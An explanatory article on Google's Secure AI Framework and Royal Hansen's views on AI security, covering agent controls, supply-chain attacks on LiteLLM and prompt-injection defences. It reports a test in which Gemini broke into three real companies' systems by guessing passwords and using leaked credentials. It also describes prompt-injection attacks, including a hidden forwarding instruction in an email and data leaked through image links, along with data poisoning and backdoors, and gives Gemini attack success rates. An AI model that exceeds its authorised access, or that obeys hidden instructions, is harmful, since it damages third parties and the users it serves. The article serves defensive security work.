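# Royal Hansen and Google's Secure AI Framework

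## Who is Royal Hansen, and why did Google publish a security framework for AI?

Royal Hansen is a vice president of engineering at Google who has led the company's central team for privacy, safety and security. In June 2023 he and Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, introduced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google's guidance for protecting AI systems from attack. It has six broad elements, and Google meant it for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Google has since extended SAIF to AI agents, which use tools and take actions to reach a goal. The framework also became the basis of an industry project, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

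An AI model is a large file of numbers that a computer has adjusted by training on data. People use it through ordinary software, such as web pages, servers and databases. An attacker can target the model, the data or any of the surrounding software. Hansen bases much of his case for the framework on how ordinary most of these parts are.

### From banks to Google

Hansen studied computer science at Yale, along with Arabic and the Middle East, and held a Fulbright fellowship at the United Arab Emirates University. MIT Technology Review's speaker profile, *Royal Hansen*, is the fullest public record of his career. He started as a software developer at Sapient, then built a security practice for financial clients at @stake, a small firm that Symantec later bought. Part of the work was breaking into banks, at their request, to test their controls. In a Brunswick Review interview, *On security,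 digital hygiene & the cobbler's children* (2025), Hansen likened this work to the 1992 film *Sneakers* and said he stayed in finance for so long because "bankers were the people who cared".

Hansen managed technology risk, application security and disaster recovery at Morgan Stanley and Fidelity Investments. At Goldman Sachs he was a managing director and global head of application security, data risk and business continuity planning. Just before Google, he was executive vice president for enterprise IT risk and information security at American Express. He joined Google in about 2018 because he thought security work there would reach every industry, not only banks.

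Hansen is a vice president of engineering at Google, but the sources are unclear on whether he still leads its Privacy, Safety and Security team. The biography that Congress holds, *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google*, includes the sentence "Most recently, he led the Privacy, Safety and Security team", which sounds like a job he has left. The same sentence appears in a 2025 conference profile, Warsaw Security Forum's *Royal Hansen*. Yet he opened his testimony to two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025 with "I serve as Vice President of Privacy, Safety, and Security Engineering" (Hansen 2025, *Testimony of Royal Hansen*), and Google Cloud printed an equivalent title above an article of 27 February 2026 (Hansen 2026, in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). Another executive, Evan Kotsovinos, signed Google posts as "Vice President - Privacy, Safety & Security" in October 2025 and March 2026.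 None of these documents explains the overlap.

The overlap also affects which views can be attributed to Hansen himself. He wrote the launch post with Venables, and he testified on Google's behalf, using the first person plural throughout. The interviews are the best guide to what he thinks. *How we're securing the AI frontier*, by Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), announced SAIF 2.0, the extension to agents, in October 2025. Four Flynn is a security vice president at Google DeepMind. The same pair signed a March 2026 post on funding for open-source security, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026). When a House subcommittee took up AI security again in June 2026, Google's witness was the head of its threat intelligence group, whose statement is *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026). These three texts are evidence of Google's position but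 do not show what Hansen himself believes.

### Four ways to attack an AI system

In the launch post Google named four risks specific to AI systems. The examples here are simple illustrations of each.

A company spends heavily to train a model, and the result is a file that can be stolen. An intruder who copies the file from a badly guarded server can run the model without the limits its owner put on it.

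**Data poisoning** is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose a firm trains a spam filter on messages its users marked as junk or genuine. A spammer who opens thousands of accounts and marks his own messages as genuine trains the filter to let them through. Hansen warned in February 2026 that attackers can also use training data to plant a back door, a behaviour that stays hidden until the attacker supplies the right trigger.

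In a **prompt injection** attack, the attacker hides instructions in what a model reads so that the model will follow them. For example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message contains an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and a vulnerable assistant carries it out. Specialists call this form indirect because the attacker leaves the text where the assistant will find it, rather than typing it into the assistant.

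Attackers can **extract confidential training data** that a model has memorised. For example, if a clinic trains a chatbot on old correspondence with patients, a stranger could ask it well-chosen questions and get a real patient's name and diagnosis, even if the clinic's database is secure.

### The launch of June 2023

Google released SAIF on 8 June 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reported that Hansen and Venables wrote the post. They called SAIF a "conceptual framework" and published it with a short summary and a set of examples for practitioners. Their stated aim was for organisations to deploy AI models that are secure by default, with protection already on and no action needed from the user.

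Google published the framework when it did because companies were quickly building generative AI into their products. It worried that security would be an afterthought, as data protection had been with social media, according to Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023). Venables told Axios that basic measures could manage many of the risks of AI, and that even firms looking for more advanced approaches had "got to have the basics right as well".

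Google attached five commitments to the launch:

- to gather industry partners for SAIF and to help develop two outside standards, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001;
- to work directly with customers and governments on assessing AI risks, including through workshops;
- to share what its threat intelligence teams learned about attacks involving AI;
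- to widen its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to cover AI safety and security;
- to keep delivering secure AI products with partners such as GitLab and Cohesity, and to publish open-source tools for putting SAIF into practice.

The bug bounty followed later in 2023. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Hansen and Laurie Richardson, then Google's vice president for trust and safety, extended the company's rewards to attacks specific to generative AI. The commitment to work with partners led to CoSAI, which launched in July 2024. Several other commitments, such as "continuing to publish best practices", are too vague for an outsider to tell whether Google has kept them.

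Google also cited two precedents for security work spreading beyond the company. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which Google had launched with others, is a graded standard for proving how software was built. BeyondCorp is Google's model for controlling access to internal systems.

Before BeyondCorp, companies commonly guarded the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside it, so an intruder who infected one office computer could reach almost everything. BeyondCorp checks each request for access, wherever it comes from, against the person's identity, the condition of the device and the circumstances of the request. An employee can get access from a café on a healthy company laptop, but plugging an unknown machine into an office socket isn't enough. This approach is generally called zero trust, and Hansen told Congress that Google developed it after Chinese attacks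 on the company more than 15 years earlier.

In 2023, Google claimed that BeyondCorp had "led to the zero trust principles which are industry standard today". SecurityWeek repeated that account and said Google hoped SAIF would do the same for AI. The parallel is loose, because Google built BeyondCorp in response to a break-in it had suffered, while the experience behind SAIF, as Hansen tells it, began in 2011 with a team that used AI to solve security problems. His usual examples are Gmail's spam filter and the malware checks in the Play Store. These show long experience in using AI for defense, but less obviously in defending a chatbot that any stranger can talk to, which is a much newer kind of product.

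### Twenty-five years of practice

Hansen gave his reasons at greatest length in *SAIF*, an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer. He and the host, Guy Podjarny, recorded it after the launch, since they go through the published framework element by element. Hansen mentions joining Google five years earlier, and he told Brunswick Review in 2025 that he was "going on seven years" there, so they probably recorded the episode in late 2023 or early 2024.

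Hansen told Podjarny that his biggest worry about AI and security was that society would throw away its past investment in securing software, data and infrastructure as it hurried to adopt AI. This would create new vulnerabilities that had nothing to do with the AI itself. "If we lose those 25 years of software security expertise," he said, "we're going backwards". He did not think firms should wait until every question had an answer, because they would miss the benefits.

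The argument depends on seeing an AI product as ordinary software. Hansen describes a finished model as something like a configuration file that engineers install beside the rest of a program on a server connected to the internet. "It's all software. It's all data," he said. Anything that could go wrong with such a server before can still go wrong, whether or not anyone attacks the model. Podjarny gave the example of a flaw in MLflow, a common tool for managing machine-learning projects, that let attackers run their own commands.

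Many people who build AI systems come from research and have never worked with a security team. Podjarny observed that data scientists often experiment directly on live systems and keep poor track of which version of their data they used. Hansen agreed, and based his remedy on a Google practice that had impressed him before he joined. It dealt with cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page, which then runs in other visitors' browsers. Google put approved code for handling such input into its shared code store and scanned to see that developers were using it, instead of testing every change by tens of thousands of developers for every form of the flaw. Hansen wants equivalent building blocks for AI, "so no one ever has to think about these things".

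By 2025, Hansen had moved the neglect of basics down to second on his list of risks. He told Brunswick Review that the biggest risk was security staff failing to use AI in their own work. He still said that some AI providers, which he did not name, were "not doing the basics well" because they were busy building the next chatbot.

Hansen's case is plausible, and Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* also remarked at the launch that much of SAIF was familiar from conventional software development. But he mostly asserts the key fact. He told Congress that "the vast majority of successful attacks" exploit legacy systems, with or without AI, and gave no figure. Both interviews were also friendly. Brunswick's interviewer had worked with Hansen's team at Google, and a company that sells software security tools sponsors the podcast. The advice may still be right,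 but it suits Google's business, which includes selling cloud services with built-in protections.

Hansen added on the podcast that the line between security and safety "is blurring", particularly with AI. Security usually means defence against an adversary, and safety means preventing harm whatever the cause. An AI assistant may give dangerous medical advice because someone planted instructions in a document it read or because it is unreliable, but the harm to the patient is the same. Hansen also addressed the stakes in a talk at Yale, where he said that mistakes in digital infrastructure "are very different from when I miss a spam message", according to Yale Daily News.

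Google has kept the distinction in practice. All four attacks in the launch post involve an adversary. When Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in 2025, they directed complaints about unsafe content to the feedback button inside each product. Reports made there earn no bounty, but they said the button captures details the safety teams need, such as the model version.

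Prompt injection is the hardest case for the claim that old expertise carries over. Google's launch post compared it to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and a careless site executes it. Programmers know how to prevent this because they can tell the database which part is a command and which is data. But a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Podjarny told Hansen that prompt injection looked to him more like phishing, which never goes away, than like a flaw with a finite set of correct fixes. Hansen called that "a logical way of thinking about it" and said he thought roughly the same, though he added that everyone was still learning.

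Hansen still made the comparison in his 2025 testimony and again in his February 2026 article, where he recommended treating prompts like code. In a more cautious passage of the testimony, he called protection against indirect prompt injection "an ongoing process" that needs several layers: training the model to ignore malicious instructions, checking inputs and outputs, and placing limits on the surrounding system. The newsletter that carried his 2026 article also advertised a Google podcast on the subject, whose guest, Kevin Harris, said skilled attackers succeed against all known defences 100% of the time. If Harris is even roughly right, a firm that does everything Hansen recommends must still plan for the injections that get through.

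## What does the Secure AI Framework ask an organisation to do?

SAIF asks an organisation to protect its AI systems with the security work it already does for other software, and to add controls for the ways AI differs. Google has since added a map of 15 AI risks and, in SAIF 2.0 (October 2025), rules for AI agents.

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an AI assistant that can read their email, summarise it and send messages for them. According to Google's short implementation guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*, the company should work out exactly what the assistant is for and what data it needs before starting on the six elements. It should also bring lawyers, privacy staff and data scientists onto the team alongside security engineers, and teach everyone the basics of how models work.

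### The six elements

The first element is to extend existing security foundations to AI. The company lists the parts of the assistant: the model, the code around it, the link to the mail server and any data engineers used to tune it. It checks which of its current controls, such as encryption and access limits, cover those parts, and plans how to fill the gaps. Google also advises firms to track their code and training data, and to retrain their existing security staff, because outside specialists take a long time to learn how an organisation works. On The Secure Developer, Hansen said the starting point was knowing what software was in use, since AI projects have sometimes developed outside the IT department.

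The second element extends the company's detection and response to cover AI. Security staff work out how someone might abuse the assistant and what signs of abuse would appear in the logs, such as a burst of forwarded mail just after the assistant reads a message from a stranger. They also decide in advance who can switch the assistant off. Google wants incident plans to cover harmful or biased output too. Hansen wants ordinary developers to concentrate on the running system rather than on training, because only a few companies train large models from scratch.

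Third, Google tells firms to automate their defences. AI can take on slow jobs, such as working out what a piece of malware does, while people make the important decisions. Hansen also sees a benefit for analysts, who learn how the technology behaves by using AI tools in their daily work.

Harmonising controls, the fourth element, means using as few separate tools and rulebooks as possible. If the company already stops staff from emailing customer records to outside addresses, the same rule should cover the assistant. Hansen pointed out that before companies deploy a program, they already check that nobody has altered it, and said they should do the same for a model file.

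The fifth element is to keep adjusting. Suppose the company's red team, the specialists who attack its systems, sends the assistant a series of malicious emails and finds one that works. Google wants the company to fix the fault and also use that email to improve its defences generally. Hansen said this had to happen much faster than "a two-week sprint for each thing you learn", because models change so often. He had added three AI researchers with no security background to Google's red team.

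Finally, the company considers how the assistant fits into the rest of the business. It keeps an inventory of its models, decides which duties are its own and which are the supplier's, and sets stricter controls where a mistake would hurt people more. An assistant in the payroll office needs more protection than one that sorts replies to a marketing newsletter. On this point, Hansen talked about protecting people's bank deposits and health, and he would involve fraud teams as well as engineers.

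Google and Hansen differ slightly on whether the order matters. In the guide, Google says the elements are "not intended to be applied in chronological order". When Podjarny suggested on the podcast that a firm able to do only one should do the first, Hansen answered "Correct" and added that each ought to lead to the next. An inventory has to come early, because a company cannot monitor an assistant it does not know it has. But a company that left the sixth element until last would build the payroll assistant before asking whether payroll should have one. Google avoids this by asking companies to consider the use of AI before they start on any of the six elements.

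The guide also sets no standard that a firm can pass or fail, so no one can check a firm's claim that it follows SAIF. Hansen told Podjarny that the framework was not a recipe, and promised more detail.

### The Risk Map

Some of that detail came in the SAIF Risk Map, a diagram of an AI system that shows where each risk arises and which controls address it. Google has since donated the map's underlying data to CoSAI. Google's *SAIF Map* divides the system into data, infrastructure, model and application. It also separates the concerns of firms that train or tune models from those of firms that build products on them. In late November 2026, Google still counted 15 risks on the framework's home page. Most arise mainly in one of the four areas, but a few, such as the disclosure of sensitive data, can start in several.

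| Area | Risks that mainly arise there |
|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; excessive data handling (keeping or using data beyond permitted limits) |
| Infrastructure | Model source tampering; model exfiltration (theft of the model); model deployment tampering |
| Model | Prompt injection; model evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it); sensitive data disclosure; inferred sensitive data (private facts that the model guesses); insecure model output |
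| Application | Denial of service (overloading the model); model reverse engineering (copying a model by questioning it many times); insecure integrated components, such as a faulty plug-in; rogue actions |

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters, where someone could notice it and where a firm can reduce it. Model theft is a simple case, because the weakness and the remedy are both in the storage and servers that hold the model. Data poisoning can happen at more points, because someone can tamper with the data before the firm collects it, in storage or during training. The damage may show only when the finished model misbehaves. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, lists four controls for data poisoning: cleaning the training data, using development tools that are secure by default, checking that nobody has altered the data or the model, and limiting who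 can access them.

Prompt injection is harder to deal with because, according to Google, it is inherent in AI models. A firm that uses a language model cannot remove the source of the risk, so it filters the model's inputs and outputs and trains the model to resist attacks.

### Three rules for agents

A hidden instruction can do limited harm when a model only writes text, but the email assistant can also act. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the Risk Map, concentrates on the danger that an agent may disclose sensitive data or take a rogue action, meaning one that its user did not intend. A rogue action does not require an attacker. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to email Mike about a project, and it might email the wrong Mike.

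SAIF 2.0 has three rules for such systems, which Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, had set out five months earlier:

- An agent must have a defined human controller. The assistant takes orders from the employee who owns the mailbox, and asks that person before doing anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting a large amount of mail.
- Its powers must have limits, which should fit the task in hand. While it summarises messages, it has no need to send any. It must not be able to widen its own permissions, and the employee can inspect and withdraw them.
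- Its actions and planning must be observable. The company logs what the assistant read, which tools it used, what it produced and, ideally, its reasoning steps. It also protects the logs, because they may contain private data.

The first rule is the hardest to meet because the system must reliably distinguish its controller's instructions from all other input. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that current language models do not rigorously separate the two, so the software around the model has to do much of the separating.

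### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Hansen's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection has the same problem. Programmers keep a database's commands and data apart with parameterised queries. They send the database a fixed command with a blank in it, such as a search for a customer by surname, and supply the surname separately. If a visitor types a command into the surname box, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

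Language models have no equivalent. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025, nine days before Hansen testified to Congress. He calls comparing the two attacks dangerous. A model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers can label an email as data and train the model to respect the label, but nothing enforces it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

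David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The email assistant fits this description because it can open the employee's mailbox and a stranger cannot. One remedy David C recommends is to lower a model's privileges to those of an outside party whenever it reads something from that party. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant would lose the right to forward the employee's mail, because the stranger has no such right.

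Google's own technical documents support David C on the central point. Hansen is right about the flaw, since in both cases a computer treats a stranger's data as a command. But his comparison is misleading about how to fix it, especially when he offers input validation, the routine checking of what users type, as his model for handling prompts. A filter can look for known malicious phrases, but an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

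Hansen's practical advice to use several layers of defence is better than the comparison. He told Podjarny that training models to resist attacks was promising, but added, "It doesn't mean we'll ever rely on it solely." He also said that, almost regardless of whether someone has fooled the system, what matters is the action it takes, because "that's where the risk occurs". This is close to David C's view that fixed limits on a system's actions matter more than keeping malicious text out.

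### One malicious email, four defences

Díaz and colleagues describe a design of this kind, which combines fixed software rules with defences that use AI models. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of an inbox in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to forward messages to an outside address.

At the input, the software marks the email as untrusted. A guard model, a small model trained to spot attacks, checks it for text that reads like an instruction. It may catch a crude attempt but miss a reworded one.

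The main model is the next defence. If it was trained on similar attacks, it may ignore the instruction and summarise the message as asked, perhaps with a warning to the employee. But either model can miss an attack, and a new kind may get past both.

If that happens, the assistant tries to use its email-sending tool. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, intercepts the request and applies fixed rules. For example, a rule might prevent the assistant from writing to an outside address after reading mail from a suspicious source, unless the employee approves. Díaz and colleagues give a similar rule for shopping, which blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user's approval for those between $100 and $500. No wording in the email can change such a rule, and the company can test it in advance. But a fixed rule takes little account of context. A rule strict enough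 to stop every theft would also block the summaries that employees often want to send to clients. If the rule requires approval instead, safety depends on whether the employee reads the request before clicking.

Output checks are meant to stop leaks that don't involve the assistant's sending tool. An attacker could get the assistant to include an image in its summary, with private data written into the image's web address. When the program that displays the summary loads the image, the data goes to the attacker. That program therefore has to check or remove such links.

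An attack does not always meet all four defences. The image attack avoids a policy engine that only watches the sending tool. In the forwarding attack, the assistant has already sent the mail by the time anyone checks its summary. Once either attack succeeds, logs can help the company find out what it lost and shut the assistant down. If the assistant has a memory, someone also needs to clean it, because a stored instruction can affect later, unrelated tasks. The surest protection against the forwarding attack is an assistant that cannot send mail at all, though it would be less useful.

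### How well Gemini resists hidden instructions

In its guide, Google tells firms to measure whether their controls lower risk. The guide has no before-and-after figures for any organisation that adopted SAIF, so it doesn't show how the framework affects security. Google has published figures for one of the controls, training a model to resist indirect prompt injection.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested Gemini with invented conversations that contained private data, such as a passport number. The simulated user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that held a hidden instruction. An attack succeeded only if Gemini used a tool to send the private data to the attacker. Automated programs wrote the instructions and kept revising them based on Gemini's responses. A highly successful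 attack against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10 to develop.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. At first the results looked very good: on 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But real attackers adapt to a new model. When the team let its programs revise their attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, some did much better. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number:

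| How the program attacks | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its most promising attempts (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another suggests improvements (Actor-Critic) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adds random strings of text (Beam Search) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average across the six tests fell from about 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the attacks that used random text, but was much less effective against those in ordinary language. The calendar results better indicate how the model would handle unfamiliar situations, because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues also found that more capable models are not necessarily more secure, since a model that is better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

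These figures are for the best attack that each program found, against the model without the extra protections in Google's products, and do not cover models after Gemini 2.5. Hansen (2025) told Congress that an internal team still attacks Gemini constantly in this way. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that researchers at the security firm Tenable also found three ways to trick Gemini products into helping with data theft, one of them by indirect prompt injection. Google has since fixed the weaknesses.

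As a second defence, the team placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this greatly reduced the strongest attack's success rate, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the newly trained Gemini 2.5, which is good evidence for Hansen's advice to use several layers. But such a warning would be awkward in a real assistant, because people sometimes want to share private details, such as a passport number with a travel agent. Even at 6.2%, an attacker who reached a thousand users would succeed with about 62 of them.

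### Gemini's break-ins during a security test

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, was running an exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The company's name matched a real one, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two by using login details it found in a public repository.

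Google gave its account in a statement from Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering. It said that Gemini misidentified the three websites as part of the authorised test and stopped after determining that they belonged to real companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google also said that the break-ins caused no damage and that it had made sure the companies knew about them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but did not think it needed to disclose them publicly.

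Google also said it did not consider the behaviour to be misalignment, a term for AI systems acting against what people intend. That is hard to reconcile with its own guidance in *Focus on Agents*, which lists mistakes in sensing the environment as a cause of accidental rogue actions, a risk "sometimes known as misalignment". Gemini mistook real companies for simulated ones, which closely fits this description.

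The incident also supports the rule that an agent's powers must have limits. If the test environment had been sealed off from the internet, Gemini could have made the same mistake without reaching anyone's systems. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular mainly blames its own controls over internet access, along with its failure to notice that the fictional name matched a real domain. The paper does not name Google, but a spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same faults led to the Gemini incident.

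Logs were less help than in an ordinary office because a hacking test fills them with suspicious activity by design. A real break-in looks much like the simulated ones. Irregular says such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A source told Sabin that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If that was true of Google, it had neglected a step in its own implementation guide, under which firms should settle clear roles and responsibilities when they rely on an outside supplier.

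## How can AI supply chains be secured, and what has the Coalition for Secure AI added?

The software supply chain of an AI product consists of the code, packages, build tools, data and models that go into it. A company can check much of this before using it if suppliers record where each component came from and how they made it. CoSAI, the industry project that grew out of SAIF, publishes voluntary guidance on the subject.

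Hansen was talking about supply chains when he said "It's all software. It's all data." He told The Secure Developer that firms should track models and training data with the methods security teams had already developed for code, rather than make this "a totally separate conversation".

In February 2026, Hansen called for tamper-proof provenance for models, for orchestration servers (programs that route requests between applications, models and tools) and for the tools that agents call. The tools may be the hardest to cover because many run on someone else's servers, where the owner can change the code at any time. A company can keep its own copy of a model file and check that.

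Data is also harder to track than code. Google Cloud points out that training often consists of ad hoc steps that no one records centrally, and that systems for managing datasets are less mature than those for code. Models are also harder to check than programs, a difference Hansen's remark leaves out. An engineer who distrusts a program can read its source code, build it again and compare the results. Nobody can tell from a model's numbers how it will behave in every situation, so a customer depends more on the developer's records of how it was made.

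### Ingredient lists and build records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program and their versions. Suppose a company built its email assistant on a free agent framework, which installs dozens of other packages that nobody at the company chose. If one of them contains malware, the company can search its SBOMs to find every affected system. For AI, the list can also include models and datasets. But an SBOM doesn't verify where components came from, so a package listed under a trusted name may not have come from its usual developers.

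SLSA, which Google had cited as a precedent for SAIF, addresses that problem. It grades the build, the process that turns source code into an installable package. At the first level, the supplier publishes provenance, a record of how each package was made, but an intruder who can publish a package could also write a false record. At the second level, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. The third level adds protection inside that service, so an intruder who controls one build cannot interfere with another or reach the signing key.

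The customer still has to compare the record with what it expected, such as the project's usual code repository. A high level also doesn't guarantee good code, because if someone slips malware into the source, the service will build it and sign an accurate record of the build.

### How to sign a model

Signing applies the same idea to a finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also looks after SLSA, has a project for this. Suppose a hospital wants to download a free model that summarises doctors' notes:

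1. The developer runs each of the model's files through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different string.
2. The developer puts the file names and hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The hospital downloads the model, the list and the signature. It checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the developer it expected, then hashes the files itself and compares the results.
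4. The hospital loads the model only if everything matches. It must check first, because some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

An unsigned list of hashes on the download page would be much weaker, because an intruder who could replace the model there could probably replace the list too.

If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that it has exactly the files the developer signed, but not whether the training data was clean. The developer may unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and the check will still succeed. Nor does the signature show that the summaries are accurate or safe. Hansen also wanted to protect running models from theft, but signing doesn't help because a thief can copy a signed file as easily as an unsigned one.

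### The March attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a good test of these methods because it is close to what Hansen meant by an orchestration server. Developers use this open-source program to call more than 100 language models through one interface. Attackers got malware into its releases twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its build process. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a compromise of Trivy exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. On 24 March, 25 days after Hansen's article appeared, the attackers used their access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The malware collected login details for cloud services, databases and other systems and sent them to the attackers' server.

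Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version without specifying one. Some people would not have known they were installing LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

The packages were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI hosted the packages and its timeline shows that the first user report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive.

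The attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, stresses that they compromised the package on PyPI but not the source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed the public code would have found nothing wrong. A customer who required provenance, a signed record from the official build, would have rejected the package, because packages uploaded directly by attackers have no such record.

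But LiteLLM did not yet supply such a record, so customers could not require one. It adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that supports these records, only after the attack. LiteLLM also announced it was adding SLSA provenance, so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". It built a new release pipeline, began signing its container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program, and brought in Google's Mandiant team to help investigate.

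### The October attack

Seven months later, a second attack still succeeded. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. Staff quickly spotted the error, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but nobody revoked it.

LiteLLM had given the platform a token so that its agents could propose changes to code on GitHub. The token came from the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's powers over every repository. On 10 October an attacker used the published key to enter the platform and took the token. Granting such broad powers broke the SAIF 2.0 rule that an agent's powers should fit its task, because an agent that only proposes changes doesn't need the power to switch off the safeguards on a release.

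The attacker did this to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. The attacker first tried to get the change through normal approval but failed, because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve it. The owner's token let the attacker disable that restriction instead.

LiteLLM normally also required an account locked to a device in its office to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

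On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026), so a valid signature was no protection. Provenance might have exposed the switch, but only if it recorded the code's actual source repository and the customer compared that with the usual one. In November, LiteLLM moved to keyless signing, which leaves no long-lived key for an intruder to steal. This is sensible, but it would not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker could use the pipeline to sign the malicious version.

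### What would have protected LiteLLM's customers

Simpler precautions would have protected most customers both times. PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of every package, so a new release cannot enter a system automatically. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because the image fixed its package versions this way. But an engineer who updated a lock file during the attack would have locked in the malware.

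PyPI also suggests waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. PyPI froze the October release less than two hours after publication, and LiteLLM removed the container images within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both attacks. The main drawback is that security fixes arrive late, so PyPI advises firms to exempt them. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware in time. In March, 13 users reported it, but according to the Mozilla.ai post, a bug exposed the attack, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

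Neither attack involved tampering with a model, so signing models would not have prevented either one. This supports Hansen's view that AI products inherit the ordinary weaknesses of software. In a similar attack in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including a package from the AI company Mistral for calling its models. LiteLLM was not affected that time because it connects to Mistral's service directly instead of using the package.

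However, three cases cannot show how common attacks on models or training data are. Investigators know how to find traces of a stolen password but may miss a back door in a model.

### Rivals in one coalition

Google launched CoSAI at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024, after working for a year to bring its members together. Heather Adkins and Phil Venables signed the company's announcement, and Hansen promoted the coalition later. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists 13 other founders, including Amazon and Microsoft, which sell rival cloud services, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell rival models. The others were Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, PayPal and Wiz.

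The coalition is a project of OASIS Open, an international standards body, so it does not belong to Google. A governing board manages it, and a technical steering committee oversees the work. Corporate sponsors pay for much of this, and OASIS Open (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as the first premier sponsors.

The coalition grew from more than 30 partners by September 2024 (OASIS Open, 2024) to more than 45 by its first anniversary, according to its statement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Intel was no longer among the 11 premier sponsors listed in that statement. Five of the 11, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, were security companies, which stand to gain if firms decide they need more protection for AI.

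CoSAI's members work in four groups called workstreams. Three, set up in 2024, cover software supply chains, preparing defenders for AI, and risk governance. The fourth, added later, covers the secure design of AI agents.

The supply-chain group has published guidance on the risks in AI supply chains and on signing models. In July 2025 the coalition released principles for AI agents and a framework for defenders. In September 2025 Google donated the data behind its SAIF Risk Map, and CoSAI used it to build its own Risk Map. Google alone had decided which risks belonged on the map, but its competitors can now help revise it.

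### Is the coalition useful?

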